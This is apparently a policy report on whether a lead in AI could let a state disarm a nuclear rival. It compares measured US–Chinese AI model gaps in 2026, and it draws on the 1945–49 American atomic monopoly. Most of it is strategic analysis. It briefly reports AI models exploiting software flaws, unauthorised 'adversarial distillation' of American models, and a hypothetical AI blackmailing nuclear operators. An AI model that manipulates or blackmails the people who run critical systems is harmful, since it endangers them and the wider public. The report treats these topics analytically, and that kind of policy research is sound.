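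Most of these agreements are cheap talk by Patell and Guest's standard, since neither side would lose much by breaking them. Easing chip controls was the clearest exception, because it gave China a better chance of catching up. But by November Washington had imposed new curbs on AI chips, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the curbs as a threat to the détente.

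## Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A state that is sure it can retaliate with nuclear weapons has little need to rely on a stronger rival's promises, but it might have to depend on them if AI could take that ability away. To prevent retaliation, the state leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, stop the rest from launching, or shoot down any that were launched.

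Pimpale argues that a state with a large AI lead might manage this in the mid-2030s by combining all three. The argument assumes AI that can do most programming and engineering design, but it does not need superintelligence. Such AI would make satellites, missiles and interceptors cheap enough to build in enormous numbers, and Pimpale thinks high prices have protected nuclear forces more than the laws of physics have. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks no state could rely on such a plan, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy also expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI.

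### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos are easy to find because they never move. Their hardened walls offer some protection, and crews can launch the missiles before an attack arrives, a policy called launch on warning. Accurate missiles threatened silos long before modern AI. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a secret American study from 1983 that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

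AI-assisted engineering could make missiles even more accurate, so an attacker could use much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll might weaken the moral revulsion that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons, but it would not make the strike more likely to succeed. The attacker's weapons would still have to arrive before the victim's leaders decided to launch.

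Pimpale proposes finding mobile launchers with a large network of radar satellites and AI that examines the images. Radar works at night and through cloud, so neither would hide the launchers any longer, but crews could still use tunnels and decoys. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that after finding a launcher, the attacker still has to pass on its position and hit it before it moves. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover ten kilometres in 15 minutes, so by then it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres.

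In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack more feasible than one during a crisis, because the attacker would only have to search for a few submarines at sea. But the plan also involves launching thousands of radar satellites and interceptors, and a government that saw its rival doing this would probably disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise the military satellites, for example as orbital data centres, but admits that espionage could expose the scheme.

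### Submarines

Radar cannot penetrate seawater, but a moving submarine sometimes leaves a faint wake on the surface, which the radar satellites Pimpale describes could detect in certain conditions. Other satellites could use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and might detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to take over. Pimpale reports that the United States could already track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

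Horowitz doubts that drones could track submarines. The drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but they are small and carry little power, and communicating underwater is difficult. British and Chinese submarines are easier to watch because they pass through known chokepoints. Even so, Horowitz thinks monitoring them would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve.

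In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. AI already helps to separate a submarine's faint magnetic signal from background noise. It may also help researchers find better superconductors for magnetic sensors, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough there.

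A leader with a six-month head start would still be only about five years ahead, and both sides could also use AI to make submarines harder to find. The greater problem is that submarines stay in service for decades, so faster science could make every country's existing fleet more vulnerable, whoever was ahead. That could undermine both sides' confidence in retaliation without giving either a way to disarm the other.

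Fearon mentions an unusual countermeasure, a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy ships and drones could hardly follow them there. But if satellites could detect submarines, they would have a much smaller area to search in a lake than in an ocean.

### Command networks

An attacker that disabled the enemy's command network might stop every weapon at once, including those it could not find. AI is already good at finding software flaws, but Pimpale doubts that it could simply hack into a launch-on-warning system, and expects cyberattacks to be more useful for confusing or delaying the victim's leaders.

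Fearon expects nuclear powers to respond by isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and by authenticating orders with random codes printed on paper. He points out that damage to communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but thinks a world with such an AI would have bigger problems than nuclear war.

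Interfering with a command network could also cause the launch it was meant to prevent. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists warn such interference could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. A state that fears losing contact with its forces can arrange for them to fire without orders from the top. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Such a system makes an attack on the leadership less useful but an accidental launch more likely.

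### Missile defence and the price of a disarming strike

Pimpale's plan depends on missile defence, because even a very good first strike would probably miss some weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but the United States could then engage only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent, and a single submarine can carry many times that many warheads.

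Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The United States has begun work on space-based defences under Golden Dome, which Donald Trump announced in January 2025. Whether anyone could afford a system on Pimpale's scale depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can exhaust the defender's budget by building more missiles. That strategy would fail if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

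That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. Pimpale forecasts that they will become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, and decoys could cost less than either. The forecast relies partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing.

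Pimpale replies that manufacturing costs include a lot of hidden desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, so AI could save more on them. These are good reasons to expect large savings, but the argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival only a few months behind in AI could soon build its own missiles and decoys more cheaply.

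Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. The rival could use weapons that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile interceptor could stop, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A desperate state might also smuggle weapons into the leader's territory in advance. AI might detect the smugglers too, but each added defence is another system that has to work perfectly.

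### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose that a state has 100 weapons capable of surviving an attack, and that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five weapons survive on average. The chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

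Missile defence greatly improves these odds. If interceptors stop nine out of ten surviving weapons, each of the original 100 has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, and the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of escaping retaliation entirely. If every weapon carries four warheads that the interceptors must stop separately, the attacker's chance of escape falls to 18 per cent.

In a real attack, however, the outcomes for different weapons would not be independent. One intrusion into the command network might stop every launch, and an error in the software that reads radar images might hide a whole class of launchers from the attacker. The table compares three cases without missile defence. In each, the attacker destroys 95 per cent of the weapons on average.

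| How the outcomes are linked | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | If some survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.6% | Usually two to nine weapons |
| One method destroys everything or nothing | 5 | 95% | All 100 weapons |
| A shared system works nine times in ten | 5 | 81% | About 49 weapons if the system fails |

In the third case, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon when the shared system works, but only about a 51 per cent chance when it fails. Relying on a shared system makes complete success far more likely, but failure is far more destructive because many more weapons survive to retaliate.

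The chance of success an attacker needs depends on what it stands to lose. A leader who thinks retaliation would be 20 times as bad as dominance would be good should attack only if the chance of complete success is above 95.2 per cent (20 ÷ 21). None of the three cases reaches that threshold, although the second comes very close.

### Could an attacker trust its odds?

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could not know which row of the table it was in. Engineers can learn how reliable an air traffic system is by running it every day, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, which are full of assumptions about how thousands of machines and people would behave. AI might improve the simulations, but the attacker would have no good way of checking whether it had. In the third case, the outcome depends on the one-in-ten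 risk that the shared system fails, and the attacker could not learn the size of that risk without a real attack.

The victim can also add to the uncertainty by choosing patrol routes at random, which leaves no pattern for an AI to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a disarming strike possible. RAND makes a similar argument about ordinary battles, but it is weaker there because an army can miss a few tanks and still win, so approximate answers can be enough. They are less useful for a disarming strike, which fails if it misses a single submarine.

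Pimpale expects the victim to adapt too, by building more silos, launchers and submarines or raising its alert level, but thinks the leader could respond to each countermeasure faster because it has better AI. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to go from gaining a sufficient AI lead to being ready to attack. A rival six months behind would have similar AI for most of that time. The plan is therefore much more plausible if the leader is several years ahead and the rival does little to protect itself than if the lead is short and the rival is alert.

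The leader might not have to attack. Pimpale thinks that if the leader displayed its new forces, the rival might conclude that it could not win a nuclear war and give in. But the doubts that should deter the leader from attacking would also give the rival a reason to resist. Fearon compares such a contest to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. He notes that even North Korea has resisted American pressure to give up its nuclear weapons. A leader that had greatly improved its odds, but still expected to lose a few cities, would face a similar problem.

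Fearon has the stronger argument if the lead lasts months. The argument applies less well to a leader who is reckless or cornered, or who has overconfident advisers, because such a leader might attack without good evidence that the plan would work.

### What leaders believe

Even if AI cannot defeat a second strike, governments may fear that it can. Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its nuclear forces will largely determine how it uses AI. A government that fears losing its weapons is more likely to automate its warning systems or adopt launch on warning, while one that is sure it can retaliate has no need to hurry and can keep people in charge of warnings and launches. Horowitz adds that people often overrate a new technology at first and later trust it too little, so the fear could be greatest while AI's military abilities are still modest.

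Some Chinese military researchers already fear that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. The New York Times found these warnings in a November 2026 review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for China's missiles to survive.

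Other Chinese studies examine how AI could help China's own missiles get past enemy defences. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, notes that the review found fears and forecasts but no proof that AI can already locate China's missiles, and included no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also have professional reasons to emphasise threats. Still, the review suggests that these fears might make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

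China has been expanding that arsenal for years, from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 now, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing's main motive is fear of American counterforce strikes and missile defences. Chinese leaders settled the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, well before today's AI models existed. AI has since added to that fear, but the expansion would probably have happened anyway.

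American officials often read the buildup differently. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes one who said in February that China might match the American arsenal within four or five years. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds no evidence that the current expansion will lead to parity. Even the Pentagon's highest past projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the present American stockpile. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes China's motives as still uncertain.

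Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, it would need 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has made only about half the warheads it will eventually assign to its silo-based DF-31B missiles. But an attacker that doesn't know which silos are empty would still have to strike them all.

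At sea, China has been fitting its submarines with the JL-3 missile and building more submarines, including a new class. The older JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The JL-3's longer range lets submarines threaten more targets while staying closer to home, where Chinese forces can protect them. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of that missile at its full range.

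These measures do not yet protect China well against a surprise attack in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, although some submarines may carry them on patrol. They also doubt that Xi Jinping would normally hand warheads to the armed forces now that he has purged leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. China could make its forces less vulnerable to surprise by keeping more warheads on missiles, which the Pentagon expects it to do by 2030. The Pentagon also says China has begun building a launch-on-warning system.

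Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely even if a leader believes AI has improved the odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, and launch on warning would make such a crisis more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that an officer in Petrov's position who had learned to trust an AI system might accept its warning.

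## How long a lead would last

Preparing to disarm a nuclear rival would take years, so it matters whether a lead in AI lasts three months or three years. Tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. A military lead could be much longer or shorter, because it also depends on how quickly each side builds its models into its forces.

### Measured gaps in 2026

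Most researchers measure the gap as the time since an American model first reached the level that a Chinese model has now. Raschka does this with a general index of AI ability from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears. Barry makes the same kind of comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cybersecurity tests.

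The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each AI model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer model from Z.ai, a Beijing company.

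Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used newer networks with stronger defences and found that Moonshot's model performed about as well as one Anthropic had released in June.

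| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI | December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
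| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

The gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. American models improved greatly over this period, but their overall lead grew by only about a month. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a follower on the same path stays the same number of months behind.

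In the short run, the gap between American and Chinese models changes abruptly. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models between late July and late October, while American companies released a series of flagships. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap on one index from 12 points to three. A government looking only at September's rankings could have concluded that China was falling behind permanently.

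### Why public gaps can mislead

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 model about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97 per cent to 92 on a public set of mathematics problems, but lost by 44 per cent to 60 on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the answers may leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, also finds a smaller gap on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten).

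JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues instead that the gap in models is narrower than benchmarks suggest, citing China's many AI engineers and its models' growing market share. Those strengths matter in commerce, but private tests better indicate what a model can do on an unfamiliar military task.

Two reports on Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, gave very different impressions of it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after K3's release in July, when it had just beaten the leading American models in a test of website coding. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so 20 times on average.

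Companies also have models that they have not released. If each side finishes its models some time before it releases them, then

true model lead = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

The gap between public releases may understate the American lead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American companies were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese companies pressed ahead. If the public gap is three months, and the American company waits four months to release its model while the Chinese one waits one, the true lead is six months.

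But Chinese companies delay releases too. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its own online service on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from 23 October reduces Raschka's 64 days to 52. The Chinese armed forces might also have access to models that no outsider has tested.

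### How followers catch up

Publishing research helps followers even when a company keeps its model secret. A developer that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Published weights save even more time, because other developers and governments can run the model themselves. Published weights currently benefit other countries more than China, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Russia, which has no comparable models of its own, could run K3.1 Pro if it had enough chips.

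Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers but that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier ones. If more of them stayed in China or returned there, the American lead would probably shrink even without theft.

A follower could catch up faster by stealing the leader's model than by training its own. If spies copied the weights two months after the leader finished training, a six-month lead would shrink to two months, provided the follower had the chips to run the model.

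A follower can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, developers collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model on them. *Sharper* (2026), a collection from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes "adversarial distillation" as a way for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of chips by gaining unauthorised access to American models.

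People disagree about how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that they depend on it entirely, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture. This is reasonable evidence against complete dependence, but Moonshot could have collected useful answers from American models before the defences improved, and could have combined distillation with its own innovations.

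The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why K3 failed at the hardest hacking tasks. If so, the limit does not seem to have lasted long. Moonshot released K3's successor three months later, and it matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, although those tests were different from the ones K3 failed.

Distillation can help a rival's armed forces directly. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic AI systems for defence, based on a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Papers and patents are evidence of research, not of working weapons, but these suggest that an American commercial model can shorten the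 time China needs to field military AI as well as the American lead in models. Military researchers can use the model's answers to build specialised systems before China has an equally good general model.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Computing power is the most obvious barrier to catching up, and JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage. The United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. If the computing power used to train the best models grows fivefold every year, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's largest training run about a year later by using the same share of it. The measured gaps are shorter, so under this assumption Chinese developers are making up part of the difference through better methods, distillation or concentrating more of their chips on their largest training runs.

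Export controls are meant to preserve the hardware advantage. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that letting China buy Nvidia's H200 chips would threaten it. Washington has since tightened its rules on AI chips again, but the chips China has already bought will work for years. Egan and Michelle Nie therefore recommend concentrating on chipmaking equipment. Equipment controls have a longer effect than controls on finished chips because they limit what China can make for years to come, rather than what it can buy now.

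These controls are politically difficult to maintain. JPMorganChase notes that Washington has hesitated to retaliate against China while the United States depends on Chinese critical minerals, and that American AI companies argue that the restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay ahead. China is also developing substitutes, and DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips. China has more room than the United States to expand its electricity supply. If electricity became scarcer than chips, the American advantage in hardware would matter less.

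Secrecy also protects a lead, because a rival cannot distil a model it cannot access. In June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). But a company that keeps its best model to itself cannot sell it or learn from customers' use of it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback, and treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability.

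Automated AI research could increase the lead in terms of progress, and Segal thinks self-improving systems might prevent other countries from catching up. Automation would increase the American lead most if China had too few chips to automate its own research.

None of these measures has kept a capability exclusive for long. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will have the abilities of today's best closed models.

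### From a lead in models to a lead in forces

The fielded edge is the period in which only the leader has working forces. It equals the model lead plus the follower's fielding time minus the leader's. With a six-month model lead and 24 months of fielding on both sides, the edge lasts six months. If the leader needs 36 months and the follower 24, the follower is ready six months before the leader. If the follower needs 36 months and the leader 24, the leader's edge lasts 18 months.

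The leader loses its whole edge if its fielding time exceeds the follower's by more than its lead in models. Suppose that lead is Raschka's three months and both sides plan to field their forces in 36 months. If the leader overran by 10 per cent and the follower finished on time, the leader would lose 3.6 months and finish second. Major weapons programmes often overrun by far more. The uncertainty about fielding times is therefore probably larger than the disagreement over whether China is three or eight months behind.

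A state can buy drones, organise its data and train crews before the model arrives, which shortens the time it needs afterwards. A follower that expects to catch up has good reason to do this, and it can watch the leader's early exercises to see what works.

Cyberweapons avoid these long timetables and can be cheap to use. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn a published Firefox security fix into a working attack for roughly $1,000. If both sides can use a new model within weeks, a lead in hacking would last about as long as the lead in models, roughly four to seven months.

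The leader could spend those months on defence instead. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a Chinese model with similarly strong abilities was available without meaningful safeguards. Defenders had gained time to make repairs, but any flaw still unfixed by then was exposed to many more attackers.

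### What if AI speeds up fielding?

AI could also help armed forces write software, design equipment and plan tests. In the earlier case, the leader has a six-month model lead but needs 36 months to field its forces, while the follower needs 24. Suppose technical work takes 12 of those months on each side, and approvals, contracts, construction and training take the remaining 24 months for the leader and 12 for the follower.

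| What AI speeds up on both sides | Leader ready | Follower ready | Fielded edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 36 | Month 30 | −6 months |
| All work, twofold | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| All work, fourfold | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Technical work only, fourfold | Month 27 | Month 21 | −6 months |

If AI speeds up all the work equally, the difference between the two fielding times shrinks and the model lead matters more. If fielding were almost instant, the leader would get its full six months. But if AI speeds up only the technical work, both sides save nine months and the follower still finishes first. A better model does not shorten the time the leader spends waiting for approval or funding.

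One side may also be better than the other at using AI to field forces faster. If only the leader used AI to halve its fielding time, its forces would be ready in month 18, a year before the follower's. If only the follower did so, its forces would be ready in month 18 and the leader's in month 36.

Later models should be easier to field than the first. Once both sides have drones and networks that accept new software, an upgrade might take the leader one month and the follower two. With a three-month lead in models, the leader would then field each new generation four months before the follower. It would stay ahead as long as both sides kept this pace, but only by about four months of progress.

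If a state has a six-month lead in AI models but takes 36 months to field them, while its rival takes 24, it could field them six months before its rival either by cutting its fielding time to 24 months or by tripling its model lead to 18 months. No lead measured in 2026 was anywhere near 18 months.

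## What states with a passing advantage have done

The best-documented case of a short military lead is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted much longer than any lead yet measured in AI. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Americans did not attack the Soviet Union in that time and won few concessions from it with the bomb, partly by choice and partly because their monopoly was much weaker than it looked.

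### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret for decades. The Department of Energy (1993) published official figures, which are lower than the estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Official figure | NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
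| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Few of these bombs were ready to use. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had just taken charge of them, warned President Truman that the supply was inadequate. The country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, says the standard model took a long time to put together, was too large and heavy, and had a weak tail. Most of the wartime staff had gone home. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes an August 1946 warning from Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, that the country lacked "an organization capable of assembling an atomic weapon on short notice."

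The air force was no better prepared. In a West Point paper, Battle counts only 22 bombers able to carry the weapon in 1947. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, their crews would have needed five or six days to leave their base in New Mexico, collect the bombs from the commission and fly on to a forward base.

The war planners had no access to stockpile figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The United States had nine bombs at the time. The planners expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers, so perhaps six bombs would have reached their targets.

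By early 1949 the American war plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. In May a committee led by the air force general Hubert Harmon reported that this attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make Moscow surrender. The Soviet army could probably have overrun most of Western Europe. An earlier plan put the strength of the Soviet Union and its satellites at 197 divisions and that of the Western allies at 17. The American nuclear monopoly was therefore a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

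American atomic forces improved quickly towards the end of the monopoly. Tests in 1948 proved designs that got more power from the same material, and mass production began in March 1949. If 1949 counts as the year the United States had a working atomic force, it took about four years to field one. The Soviet Union needed roughly six years after its first test before it could do comparable damage to the United States. The formula for the fielded edge adds the four-year lead in testing to the six years of Soviet fielding and subtracts the four years of American fielding, which gives about six years, from 1949 to 1955. By this rough estimate, the American advantage was most usable after the monopoly had ended.

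### Who wanted a preventive war, and why there was none

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, wanted a showdown with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

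Similar ideas were common in the armed forces, although the historian Gentile notes that officers were often cryptic about them because attacking first offended a powerful American ideal. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, called for reconsidering preventive war and argued that the name was wrong because the country was already at war. His successor, Curtis LeMay, argued for what this report calls a pre-emptive attack, saying he did not want to attack Russia tomorrow but did not want to wait for the first blow either.

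Public advocacy of preventive war peaked in 1950, after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should consider starting a war for the sake of peace. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he only needed the order to attack, and the air force suspended him. Time's *Background For War* says that Truman effectively muffled official discussion of the idea, but that ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

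Truman's aversion to using the bomb mattered a great deal. Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons, describes how the defence secretary asked Truman at a meeting in July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he refused the request. He had also said repeatedly that he never wanted to use the bomb again, though in September he assured military leaders that he would if he had to.

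The government had no written policy on using atomic weapons until that month, three years after Hiroshima. The policy, NSC-30, left the decision to the president without saying when he should use them. A later policy review, NSC-68 of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because it would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably fail to make the Kremlin give in.

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had moral objections to a preventive war and also lacked the means to win one quickly, so it is hard to tell which held it back. The years after 1949 are a better test, because by then the shortage of bombs was ending.

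### How Moscow used the four years

Truman expected the bomb to give the United States a great geopolitical advantage, but according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, had already supplied detailed information, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

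In August 1945 the American war secretary, Henry Stimson, concluded that using the atomic monopoly to pressure Moscow would fail and might cause "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", according to Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020). The next month, at a conference in London, Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, teased his American counterpart by asking whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Stalin said publicly in 1946 that such bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

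The United States made one serious attempt at reassurance. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, it offered to give up its bombs once a strict system of international control and inspection was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and inspections later. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, which is an example of the commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, with no way to make them honour the bargain.

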